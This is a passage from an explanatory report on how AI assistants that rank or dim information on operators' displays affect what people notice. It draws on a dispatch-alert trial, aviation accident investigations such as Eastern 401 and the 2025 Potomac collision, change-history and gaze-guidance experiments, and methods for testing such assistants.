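|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

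None of the differences was statistically significant. The software was still faster than the dispatchers. Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who couldn't see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. Both groups seem to have reached their conclusion by questioning the caller, at about the same pace.

The alert also had little room to improve recognition. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers 77.5%. But the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and these were evidently easier for people too, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without an alert. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, which was impossible from a baseline of 90.5%. The observed difference of 2.6 points has a 95%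 confidence interval of roughly −2 to 7, so the alert may have helped a little.

In the group that saw the alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) were false, meaning that the call was not a confirmed cardiac arrest. Doubting the alerts was reasonable, but it was a mistake in the 22 calls where a correct alert was on the screen and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not check whether it had picked up something they had missed.

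Accepting every alert would have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls over the 16 months and increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Blomberg and colleagues suggest reducing the false alerts and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They add that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at handling calls without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

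Nobody tracked the dispatchers' eyes, so the trial does not show whether they failed to notice those 22 alerts or noticed them but did not believe them. A bigger alert would help only if they had not noticed. The trial also left out the arrests that the software missed, about one in seven. A dispatcher who had come to rely on the alerts might have been slower to recognise those arrests, though this was probably a small risk for dispatchers who largely ignored the alerts.

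### The order of findings in AI-written text

When a language model summarises a patient's record, it puts some findings before others. This causes only a short delay if the doctor reads to the end. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word summary takes 100 seconds to read, so the doctor would see a dangerous potassium level about a minute and a half later in the last line than in the first. The greater risk is that the doctor stops early, because a colleague interrupts or because the first problem in the summary seems to explain the patient's symptoms. The potassium level then goes unnoticed until someone returns to the summary or repeats the test.

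Evidence from worklists and alerts applies only indirectly to summaries. A radiologist will eventually open every scan on a list, but a doctor may not finish reading a summary. A summary doesn't interrupt the doctor, so it may be more like the icon in the neurology clinics than the pop-up, although the doctor has usually asked for the summary and intends to read at least some of it.

The Singapore study comes closer, because the software there drafted each report from a list of findings that the AI had detected. Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one that it had left out in only 3.1%. These figures could mean that the AI listed too much and missed little, or that radiologists checked the list carefully but looked less hard for anything beyond it, since it is easier to reject a finding on the screen than to think of one that isn't there. The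 same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays without AI, so comparing the two sets of reports could show whether they left out findings with AI that they had included without it. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess such discrepancies, or whether the drafts changed what doctors did next for the patients.

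## Has unnoticed but displayed information contributed to accidents?

In at least one fatal crash, investigators concluded that the crew had failed to notice a descent that their instruments showed correctly. Other accidents are harder to classify, because the operators noticed a warning but misjudged it, or because they needed to notice that a signal had stopped. None of the accidents below involved an AI system that ranked or dimmed information, so they are evidence only of how operators overlook or misread what is in front of them.

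### The Everglades crash of 1972

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades on autopilot while they worked on the light. Eight minutes after they reported the problem, the plane crashed into the swamp. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

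The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from the aircraft's recorders. The times below come from its report, *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

| Time before impact | What happened | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | The autopilot probably stopped holding the altitude | A light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared |
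| 2 min 40 s | A pilot probably reduced engine power, and a steady descent began | The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent |
| 1 min 34 s | The aircraft was 250 feet below its selected altitude | A chime sounded for half a second |
| 32 s | A controller asked how things were "comin' along" | The controller did not mention altitude |
| 7 s | The first officer said, "We did something to the altitude" | The instruments still showed the descent |
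| 2 s | The aircraft was close to the ground | A series of warning beeps began |

The captain may have started the problem by leaning on the control column as he turned to give an order. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilots was on, would leave the autopilot on but stop it from holding altitude. The only signs were a light and three letters going out. In the N-SEEV simulations, a disappearance was much harder to notice than a new alert in the same place.

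The aircraft lost 100 feet at that point, and nobody corrected it for about 30 seconds. The correction came as the first officer set a new heading at a controller's request, which required him to attend to the autopilot panel. Nothing similar brought his attention back to the panel during the final descent.

The NTSB believed that one or both pilots then deliberately reduced power because the aircraft was flying too fast. They probably looked only at the airspeed and missed what the other instruments showed, because they trusted the autopilot to hold the altitude. In terms of the SEEV model, they had little expectation that the altitude would change. Pilots also told investigators that they relied on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated.

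The NTSB concluded that the crew did not hear the chime. Nobody mentioned it on the voice recording or raised the nose. The recording doesn't show whether someone heard the chime without registering what it meant, but the first officer's question five seconds before impact, "We're still at two thousand, right?", suggests he had not taken in the warning.

The altitude alert also had an amber light that was supposed to flash while the aircraft was off its selected altitude. In Eastern's version of the aircraft, this light did not work below 2,500 feet, so at 2,000 feet the crew got only the half-second chime. A working light might have flashed for a minute and a half. The NTSB recommended making the light work at low altitude too. It is uncertain whether this would have saved the flight, because the crew were concentrating on a different light.

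That other light occupied nearly everyone in the cockpit. The first officer had removed its cover and jammed the cover while trying to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the second officer below to check the wheel by eye. A maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit joined in. Both bulbs in the light had burned out, and the NTSB found no other fault in the aircraft before impact.

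The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time. A post-mortem found a brain tumour that could have narrowed the captain's peripheral vision, but he had shown no sign of this and the NTSB ruled it out as a cause. The crew's inexperience with the autopilot mode they had entered by accident probably did matter. Eastern did not let its pilots fly in that mode, and the crew did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's pitch in it.

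This is the clearest example among these accidents of displayed information going unnoticed, because the altitude was displayed throughout and the crew's own words show that they had not perceived it. Nobody recorded their eye movements, so it is unknown whether they never looked at the altimeters or glanced at them without reading them.

### The silent transponder over Brazil in 2006

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 from the Brazilian airline Gol and an Embraer Legacy business jet were flying towards each other at 37,000 feet when they collided over the Amazon rainforest. The Boeing broke up, killing all 154 people on board, and the damaged Legacy made an emergency landing.

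Both aircraft should have received a collision warning. An airliner's transponder replies to radar signals with its identity and altitude, and other aircraft's collision-avoidance systems use the same replies. According to AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008), the Legacy's transponder went into standby while both pilots were absorbed in fuel calculations. They had learned only in the air that part of the runway at their next stop was closed, so they would not be able to take off from there with full tanks. Standby also disabled the Legacy's own collision-avoidance system. The pilots did not notice, and the transponder began transmitting again three minutes after the collision. Brazilian and American investigators agreed that the crew had most likely switched it off by accident.

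Air traffic controllers could also have noticed, because the Legacy's altitude disappeared from their radar displays. The flight plan called for a descent to 36,000 feet, but the controllers had never told the crew to descend. *B738 / E135, en-route, Mato Grosso Brazil, 2006*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reports that the controllers assumed the jet had descended and did not check.

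The altitude was no longer available to the controllers, but they could have noticed that it was missing. They may have noticed and used the altitude from the flight plan instead, in which case they saw the sign but failed to interpret it. As in the Everglades, the sign of trouble was something that stopped, so nothing new appeared to catch the eye of an operator who was busy elsewhere.

The investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. AeroSafety World (2009) reports that the Brazilian investigation found several causes, including a loss of situational awareness by both the Legacy's pilots and the controllers. The American investigators, in comments quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the collision to clearances that had sent the two aircraft in opposite directions on the same airway at the same altitude. In their view, the inactive transponder removed a safeguard but did not put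 the aircraft on a collision course.

### The altitude of Iran Air 655

Operators can also take the wrong value from a display. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

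The crew were reporting the aircraft's altitude, so they had not simply forgotten to attend to it. The US Navy's investigation suggested that stress and a focus on the attack they expected may have led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Similarly, the students who opened every reading that contradicted an automated diagnosis still followed the diagnosis. A more conspicuous altitude display might have helped the crew, but a lack of salience was at most part of the problem.

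### The conflict alert in Washington in 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, on separate radio frequencies. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

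| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and the instructor pilot said that he had it in sight |
| 26 seconds | The controller's conflict alert began |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and the airliner's pilots heard "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 seconds | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a blocked radio transmission kept the crew from hearing this |
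| About 1 second | The airliner's pilots saw the helicopter |

The conflict alert consisted of a tone, a flashing "CA" beside each of the two aircraft on the radar display, and a red entry in a list at the top left. According to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026), the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses when the alert began.

The controller did notice the alert. He responded after about 6 seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter. At their average closing speed, the two aircraft came more than a third of a mile nearer in that time, but 20 seconds remained before the collision. He recognised that the helicopter was "way closer" to the airliner than it should have been, but he asked its crew whether they could see the airliner, when procedures required him to warn both aircraft immediately. The instructor pilot again said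 he had an aircraft in sight. The NTSB thinks he had probably been looking at the wrong one since the first call.

The investigation considered the alert's salience for a different reason. Three algorithms could trigger the alert, each for a different kind of conflict, but it always looked and sounded the same, so the controller had to work out for himself how serious the conflict was. The NTSB concluded that more salient cues to severity would reduce this mental work and would probably speed up controllers' reactions to the most critical alerts. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) add such cues.

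The conclusion about salience is one of 76 findings. The probable cause statement begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, and also includes the system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other and the high workload in the tower. It does not include the alert's uniform appearance. Low salience may have made the controller's task harder, but the investigation does not show that a better alert would have prevented the collision.

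False alarms may have reduced the alert's effect more than its appearance did. Controllers at the airport said they often heard such alerts, including for aircraft that were flying away from each other. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, though some of these were the same alert continuing. A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 American facilities and estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. When controllers acted on a conflict, they usually did so before the alert began. The supervisor in the Washington tower, who was responsible for watching for potential conflicts, did not recall the alert.

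The pilots also had displays. The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced traffic but not its location. To find the location, the pilots would have had to look down at a screen during a demanding turn towards the runway at night. The NTSB thought it unlikely that they made a focused search for the helicopter at that point.

The helicopter pilots had tablets running an app that could show nearby aircraft. In a simulation, the app gave a warning 48 seconds before the collision, 22 seconds earlier than the controller's alert. But pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs, below their normal instrument scan, and the sound did not reach their helmets. In SEEV terms, looking at the tablets took too much effort, and the NTSB considered it unlikely that the crew were using them to watch for traffic while flying low at night.

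### Two fixed rules that withheld a warning

In both the Flight 401 accident and the Washington collision, a fixed rule suppressed a warning at low altitude. On Flight 401, the rule kept the amber light off below 2,500 feet. In Washington, the airliner's collision-avoidance system could normally follow "Traffic, traffic" with an instruction to climb or descend. During a descent, it gave no such instructions below 900 feet above the ground, so the pilots never received one.

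The designers included the second rule to avoid needless instructions, because aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other safely. Newer equipment may not need such a strict rule. When the NTSB simulated the accident with a more modern system that could give instructions at lower altitudes, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%.

These rules are the closest parallel in these accidents to an AI assistant's false negative. In each case, a system held back a warning because of the general situation, but the particular situation turned out to be dangerous. Pilots can learn a fixed altitude limit from a manual, but an operator would find it harder to predict which warnings a learned ranking will hold back, since that could change from one case to the next.

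It would also be harder to prove that such a ranking had delayed someone. The recorders on Flight 401 captured the chime and the crew's silence after it. To attribute a delay to an assistant's ranking, investigators would need a record of what the assistant displayed, in what order and how prominently, and some reason to think that the operator would have acted sooner with an ordinary display. Even the detailed timeline from Washington does not show how much faster the controller would have reacted to a different alert.

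### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was easier to predict than it was. Investigators can work back from a crash to the reading that mattered, but the operator had to pick it out from all the others without knowing that there would be a crash.

Half a minute before Flight 401 crashed, a controller saw its altitude on his radar display as 900 feet and called the crew. He testified that he had no doubt at the time about the aircraft's safety, although in hindsight the reading was an urgent warning. He knew that the equipment sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps of the radar, and the crew answered his question by calmly asking to come back and land. He also had five other flights to handle.

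Similarly, someone reading about the Washington accident learns about only one conflict alert, which was real. If 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances, a controller learns from experience that only about one in five to one in eight needs attention. This helps explain why the alert alone did not convey an emergency, though it would not justify ignoring an alert, and this controller did not ignore it.

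Even when a reading was on the display, a competent operator with the same workload might not have noticed it. Pilots in simulators missed about a third of unexpected events, though they were not unusually careless. If investigators consider only what was on the display, they blame the operator and overlook the designer's responsibility.

The 1973 investigation examined the design but left it out of the probable cause, which mentions only the crew's failure to monitor the instruments and their preoccupation with the nose wheel. The amber light appears in a letter of recommendations. Someone who read only the probable cause would not learn that this light, the more persistent altitude warning, could not have worked at the height the crew were flying.

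Hindsight can also be unfair to designers. After a crash, it is easy to see which warning should have been louder, but the designer had to choose one rule for all similar situations, including the many harmless ones. If the warning had been louder in all of them, operators might have learned to ignore it.

### The duty to scan

Operators still have a duty to check their displays, and one way to judge them without relying on hindsight is to ask whether their conduct would have been wrong even if nothing had happened. For Flight 401's crew, it would have been. Good practice and Eastern's own training required one pilot to monitor the aircraft at all times, and the captain had not made sure that anyone was doing so. An instructor in the cockpit would have objected before the aircraft lost any height. The duty was also easy to carry out, since replacing a light cover did not need both pilots,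 and a look at an altimeter during the last minute and a half would have revealed the descent.

The duty to look for unmarked items matters more when an assistant directs attention. If operators looked only at what it highlighted, nobody would find the items it had wrongly classed as unimportant. If an airline or hospital excused every failure to notice an unmarked item, its staff would have little reason to keep looking.

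The Miami controller is a harder case because the FAA had no procedure that made him responsible for warning a crew that they were too near the ground. The NTSB accepted this, but added that everyone in the system has a responsibility to alert others to an apparent hazard. It recommended that the FAA consider procedures for controllers who notice large deviations in altitude, which would turn this general responsibility into a specific task.

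A controller who has a duty to scan may still lack the attention to do it. The FAA's order on safety alerts allows for this by listing workload, traffic volume and radar quality among the factors that determine whether a controller could reasonably be expected to spot a conflict. About 10 to 15 minutes before the Washington collision, the controller felt a little overwhelmed and considered asking for a colleague to take over the helicopters, but he did not ask because one of the helicopters then left the area. The NTSB found that two controllers should have been sharing the work by the time of the collision. The supervisor who could have arranged this had been supervising for more than two hours, and the rule that gave controllers regular breaks did not apply to him.

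## What helps operators notice de-emphasised information?

Telling operators to scan more carefully does not increase the attention they have, so designers have tried to give them a second chance to notice what they overlooked, for example by keeping a record of changes or tracking where the operator looks. In most experiments on these designs, changes were easy to miss, but no assistant had dimmed or demoted anything. The results are therefore better evidence about recovering missed changes than about correcting an assistant's mistakes.

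### The change-history table

CHEX (Change History EXplicit) is a tool for naval operators who monitor aircraft on a map. It detects significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards the operator's ship, and lists each one in a table beside the map with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. The operator can sort the table, and selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes. After an interruption, the operator can read what changed instead of comparing the map with their memory of it.

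In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe a first experiment in which undergraduates had to identify the most threatening changes on a map with 13 or 40 aircraft, sometimes stopping for a minute of mental arithmetic. With an ordinary display, comparable to those the US Navy used, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence dropped by 26% once they had tried the task. With CHEX, the change awareness tool, participants became more confident, and on the 40-aircraft map their speed improved by 80% over the ordinary display.

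That overconfidence could also make a change history less useful, because operators who believe they have missed nothing have little reason to check it.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, compared CHEX with instant replay, which let people watch the period since the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. Thirty-five people, divided among five displays, monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

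| Display | Changes reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 60% | 17 seconds to report a change that happened in view, 23 seconds for one during an interruption |
| Instant replay | 60% | 22 seconds and 32 seconds |
| Replay with markers on the changed aircraft | Almost 80% | The markers disappeared when the replay ended |
| Markers on the live map | More than with either replay | The most wrong reports |
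| CHEX | 100% | The fewest wrong reports |

The markers on the live map helped people notice that an aircraft had changed but not what had changed, so they often guessed. Replay added a delay and still left people to spot the changes. They used it anyway, about 30 times per scenario, with no decline from the first scenario to the last.

St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, report that people with the ordinary map missed 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions, and 30% even of those that happened while they were monitoring.

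The response times cover only the changes that people reported correctly. They leave out the 40% of changes that people with the ordinary map never reported, so in that respect they understate the advantage of CHEX. The CHEX time of 1 second for changes in view also looks wrong. St. John and colleagues give 10 seconds for changes during an interruption and say that CHEX was 57% faster than the ordinary map overall. A time of about 7 seconds for changes in view would fit that overall figure much better.

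The experiment also favoured CHEX because the table listed and described every significant change, so people could find the answers they had to report by reading down the rows. A real detector would miss some changes. If it used the same model as the assistant that ranks or dims items, the table might also omit changes that the assistant wrongly classed as unimportant. Logging every change would avoid this but would give the operator a longer list to read.

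### A change history under heavy workload

Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested a version of CHEX that logged every change, important or not. In the first experiment, 51 students defended a simulated ship by firing missiles at hostile aircraft. They had to classify aircraft as hostile or not and judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, while watching for aircraft that became hostile. Twenty-five of the students had the CHEX table.

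The table did not help students notice critical changes. They missed 14.9% of them with the table and 13.2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and they were no faster with it. Significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship when students had the table. Students also rated the work as more mentally demanding with it (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3), although they looked at it for only about 23 seconds in each 16-minute block.

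In the second experiment, 39 other students had the simpler job of only reporting critical changes. Those who had the table missed fewer changes, responded faster and found the work less demanding. The table therefore helped people who had attention to spare but hindered those who did not. Vallières and colleagues suggest that even deciding whether to look at the table may have added to the workload.

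The contents of the table probably mattered too. In the earlier replay experiment, the software logged only significant changes and announced each one with a sound. Here no sound announced the changes, and only 8 of the 33 in each four-minute scenario were critical. Vallières and colleagues propose an algorithm that would put the most important changes at the top. Operators would spend less time reading, but a change that the algorithm underrated would again be low on a list.

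### Gaze-based guidance in drone supervision

Gaze-based guidance does not require the operator to consult a list. In *Eyes on the Mission* (January 2026), 25 students, most of them with military training, played a commander protecting a convoy. They supervised simulated drone operators from a room with three large screens and a tabletop display, while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map screen.

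After a crucial event, the software gave the commander 3 seconds to look at the relevant part of the screen. If the commander did not, it displayed a message below the map or made a status box or part of the timeline flash red.

Each student completed one mission with this guidance and one without it. Half of the score came from the convoy's remaining health, 35% from speed and 15% from reporting late air strikes. Scores were significantly higher with guidance, but only among students who had done the unguided mission first. The researchers suggest that people may need to know the task before they can benefit from guidance.

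Another possible explanation is that guidance and practice each raised scores by a similar amount. Students who had guidance on their second mission would then have gained from both. Students who had guidance on their first mission would have lost its benefit on the second but gained from practice, which would explain why their two scores were about equal. In that case, guidance would have helped both groups.

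In the study, students' median time to a first decision after an interruption was 7 seconds with guidance and 11 without it for complex decisions, and 5 seconds with guidance and 4 without it for simple ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The only evidence on awareness comes from interviews, in which one student said the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware".

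The gaze results are also hard to interpret. With guidance, students spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar (a median of 13 seconds, compared with 19), but they may have checked it less just because the convoy was doing better. The study compared 16 gaze measures between the two missions, so one could be expected to differ by chance. None of them measured how soon students looked at an event they had initially missed.

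Most of the students (88%) said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers treat this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and suggest they may have worked unconsciously. But some students described acting on the messages, so others may have read them without realising they were part of an aid. If most students did overlook the cues, the better scores are harder to explain as an effect of attention.

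A commander who has turned away from the map cannot see even a bright cue on it. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, a follow-up from June 2026, therefore tested the guidance with and without a beep and a spoken message. All 35 participants used both versions, and adding sound predicted significantly higher scores. Every mission included guidance, so the follow-up supports adding sound to the cues but does not test again whether guidance itself helps.

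### Why a recorded look does not prove noticing

Gaze-based guidance uses a look as evidence that the operator has seen an event. People can look at an item without recognising it, as radiologists sometimes do, so software that stops offering help after a look can leave the operator without a cue for an event they have not noticed.

Vallières and colleagues measured how often this might happen. They counted a change as looked at if, within 15 seconds, the student's gaze rested for at least a tenth of a second close to the aircraft or its entry in the table. By this measure, students in the first experiment looked at about 89% of the critical changes, with or without the table. They still failed to act on some of these changes, more often when they had the table.

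A minimum looking time may not reliably distinguish changes that operators noticed from those they missed. Students without the table spent an average of 0.67 seconds looking at aircraft whose changes they missed, and 1.67 seconds looking at those whose changes they detected. But people keep looking at an aircraft while they deal with it, so part of the extra second may be a result of noticing the change. Students with the table spent 1.10 seconds on changes they missed, nearly half of it looking at the table, so a cutoff that worked on one display could fail on another.

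In *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, Li and Li use machine learning to look for differences in eye movements between three kinds of failure: being blind to a warning, looking at it but failing to see it, and seeing it but misinterpreting it. They argue that each needs its own countermeasure.

### Escalation

Escalation makes an item more prominent the longer it goes without attention or the closer its deadline comes. *Please have a Look here* (Ohneiser, Gürlük et al., 2019) tested this in a simulation with five Hungarian air traffic controllers. When an aircraft was due to pass to another controller or might come too close to another aircraft, the software cued the controller to look at it, starting at a time that depended on the type of event. First it drew a frame around the aircraft's label. If the controller still didn't look, it added a pale spotlight and then a glowing ring.

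The cue disappeared as soon as the controller looked at the aircraft or moved the mouse over it, but the software kept checking whether the controller had dealt with the event. If the controller had neither dealt with it nor looked at the aircraft again after a set time, the cues started over. This gives some protection when a controller looks at the aircraft but forgets the event or never takes it in.

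That protection is useful because the eye tracker accepted any look within a few centimetres, so one look could clear the cues from several aircraft. One controller zoomed out to a map of all of Europe to see whether the system would count all the aircraft in the middle as noticed at once.

In 50 minutes of work per controller, the software cued 114 events. The controllers looked at 75 of them at the first level of escalation, 30 at the second and 9 at the third. They took 8.3 seconds on average to look at an event, and 3.1 seconds when it was a possible conflict. Ohneiser and colleagues did not record how long controllers took to look at similar events without cues, so these times don't show that escalation made anyone faster. Controllers might have looked at some of the aircraft during an ordinary scan.

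The controllers preferred working with the cues. Their average workload rating fell from 5.2 to 4.0 out of 10 on a detailed scale but stayed at 3.4 on a simpler one. With only five participants, Ohneiser and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance. One controller complained that the system sometimes drew attention away from a problem that needed it. A possible solution is to delay further cues for a short "working time" after the controller notices something important.

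Escalating as a deadline approaches also requires the assistant to know the deadline. If it has wrongly classed patient 4's falling blood pressure as harmless, it will probably also overestimate how long the nurse can safely wait. A rule based only on elapsed time, like the waiting limit in the simulated Hamburg X-ray department, avoids this error. Ohneiser and colleagues describe an earlier air traffic control system that circled any aircraft the controller hadn't looked at for a certain time, whether or not it needed attention. Most of the Hungarian controllers also wanted such a cue.

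### A minimum prominence for critical items

A designer could also set a minimum prominence for certain items that the assistant cannot override. For example, any systolic pressure under 90 could stay at full brightness with a marker beside it, even if the assistant ranked that patient last. The software in the Hungarian trial applied a similar rule. Most events began with no extra cue, but the most urgent conflict alerts always started with a frame.

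Only four of those urgent alerts occurred, and the trial did not compare them with alerts that started without a frame. A minimum level is therefore still a proposal, and that trial provides no evidence that it helps operators notice critical items. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement of each case. On Flight 401, such a rule for altitude warnings might have kept the amber light working below 2,500 feet, though the crew could still have missed it.

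The minimum salience for critical items would have to be high enough to attract attention, not just keep them readable. In the French air traffic control experiment, people missed some coloured alerts even when the text blinked. The designer also has to decide in advance which items are critical, so a minimum gives no protection against an unforeseen fault. If every team adds its own alarms to the list, the protected items will compete with each other for attention.

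### Displaying the assistant's uncertainty

An assistant that dims an item could also show how sure it is that the item is unimportant. In the Shuttle example, the assistant estimated the probability of a leak at 0.3 and did not highlight the decisive reading. If it had added that a slightly higher estimate would change its advice, the engineer would have had a reason to look at the reading.

This is a proposed remedy for wrongly dimmed items, and experiments with other kinds of assistant suggest that it would have to be specific. Manzey and colleagues warned their students that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, but many still followed its wrong diagnosis. A general warning applies equally to every item, so it doesn't help the operator choose which one to check.

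Displaying uncertainty would also not help, and could do harm, when the assistant is confidently wrong. If the assistant wrongly put the probability of a leak at 0.02 and displayed high confidence, the engineer would have even less reason to check. The indicator takes time to read, and marking every uncertain item would make the assistant's least reliable judgements some of the most conspicuous things on the screen.

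### Practice with an assistant that fails

Operators could practise with an assistant that sometimes dims the wrong item. In a naval exercise, for example, it might dim an aircraft that then turns towards the ship. Afterwards, an instructor could replay the moment when the trainee should have noticed.

Experiments give some support to the idea behind practice with mistaken dimming. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, an aid's failures seemed to affect people more than its successes. Yeh and Wickens found that unreliable cues helped people find unmarked targets but made them worse at finding marked ones. These experiments involved wrong advice and wrong cues, however, so practice with mistaken dimming is still a proposal.

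Practising with an assistant's failures could make operators trust a good assistant too little. If failures are much more common in training than in real work, operators may check dimmed items when their time would be better spent on highlighted ones. They might also learn to catch only the kinds of failure they practised.

### The cost of restoring too many items

Any item that regains prominence takes attention from the others. In the earlier example, the assistant dimmed seven of the ten areas, lowering their weight from 1 to 0.5. Suppose escalation now raises the weight of some of the dimmed areas to 5. The table gives the average time the operator then takes to look at an event.

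| Dimmed areas that escalate | Event in an escalated area | Event in an undimmed area | Event in an area that is still dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 13 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 1 | 4.4 seconds | 22 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 3 | 8 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 7 | 15.2 seconds | 76 seconds | – |

Escalating one area is worthwhile if that area matters. If all seven escalate, the operator takes 76 seconds to reach an event in one of the three areas the assistant originally considered important, compared with 20 seconds had the assistant done nothing. Restoring the seven areas only to their original weight would be less harmful, but the operator would again take 20 seconds to reach an event in any area, so the assistant's emphasis would have achieved nothing. These weights are again invented.

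In the first CHEX experiment, people did no better when the software drew a red circle on the map for each change in the table than when they had an ordinary table alone. The circles all looked alike, and St. John and Smallman argue that they cluttered the map without helping people decide where to start.

*Eyes on the Mission* also describes an experiment by Frame and colleagues in which people identified the essential elements of a scene for military intelligence. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle, while another highlighted only the most relevant elements. People did better with the selective aid, but it also marked less obvious objects, such as weapons and gas canisters, so fewer highlights may not be the only reason.

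The best balance between making changes visible and limiting clutter may change during a shift. For people supervising a mission, St. John and Smallman found that it worked better to put new messages on the map and hide older ones until someone asked for them. They suggest that the extra clutter on the map may be worth accepting just after an interruption, when the operator's main job is catching up. During ordinary monitoring, when other tasks compete for attention, they prefer to keep the changes in a table at the side.

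## How can an assistant's effect on attention be tested before use?

A designer can measure the effect of an assistant's emphasis by showing operators the same data and events on displays that differ only in that emphasis. For the nurse's monitor, a simulator would replay the six minutes in which patient 4's blood pressure falls from 118 to 84. Each nurse would see one of three versions, chosen at random, all with the same numbers in the same places and the same interruptions.

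| Version | Patient 2's heart rate | Patient 4's blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis absent | Ordinary digits | Ordinary digits |
| Emphasis correct | Ordinary digits | Red frame |
| Emphasis wrong | Red frame | Ordinary digits, or dimmed digits if the assistant uses dimming |

Correct emphasis and wrong emphasis can each be compared with no emphasis, to measure how much the assistant helps when it is right and how much harm it does when it is wrong. A trial that compares only the old display with the new assistant combines these two effects, and often includes the effects of other changes, such as the AI-drafted reports in the Singapore study.

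Each patient's position on the screen should vary from nurse to nurse, in case one corner is easier to see. Before the test, the nurses should work with the assistant at the accuracy it will have on the ward, because that accuracy affects how much they rely on it.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | Eye tracker | The nurse may look without taking the number in |
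| Noticing time | The nurse presses a key or speaks on seeing a problem | The instruction to report problems makes the nurse look for them |
| Time to correct action | The simulator logs what the nurse does | The nurse may have noticed but be busy, or unsure what to do |
| Misses by the deadline | Count the nurses who have not noticed in time | The result depends on the deadline |

Clinicians should set the deadline before the test, based on how long treatment can wait. Otherwise the designer could choose a deadline that makes the assistant look good.

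Missed events have no noticing time, and leaving them out can make a bad display look fast. Suppose ten nurses use the plain display, and five notice the falling pressure after 20 seconds and five after 50, an average of 35 seconds. Another ten use the display with the wrong emphasis, and five notice after 20 seconds while five still have not noticed at the 60-second deadline. The average for those who noticed is 20 seconds, so the worse display looks faster. Counting each miss as 60 seconds raises the average to 40, which is still too low if some nurses would have taken longer. Reporting the share of nurses who have noticed after 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on is safer.

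Testers also need to report results separately for the items the assistant played down. Suppose a test contains 100 events, of which the assistant highlights 95 and dims 5. Nurses miss 10 of the 100 on the plain display. With the assistant, they miss 2 of the highlighted events and 3 of the dimmed ones. Total misses fall from 10 to 5, but nurses miss 60% of the events the assistant wrongly dimmed.

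The assistant did not necessarily cause all of those misses, because the events it wrongly dims may also be hard for people to see. A fair test would compare them with misses of the same five events on the plain display. If nurses miss three of them there too, dimming did no measurable harm. Five events are too few to show whether dimming causes misses, but adding many more wrongly dimmed events to each session would teach the nurses to distrust the assistant.

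### Surprise events and sample sizes

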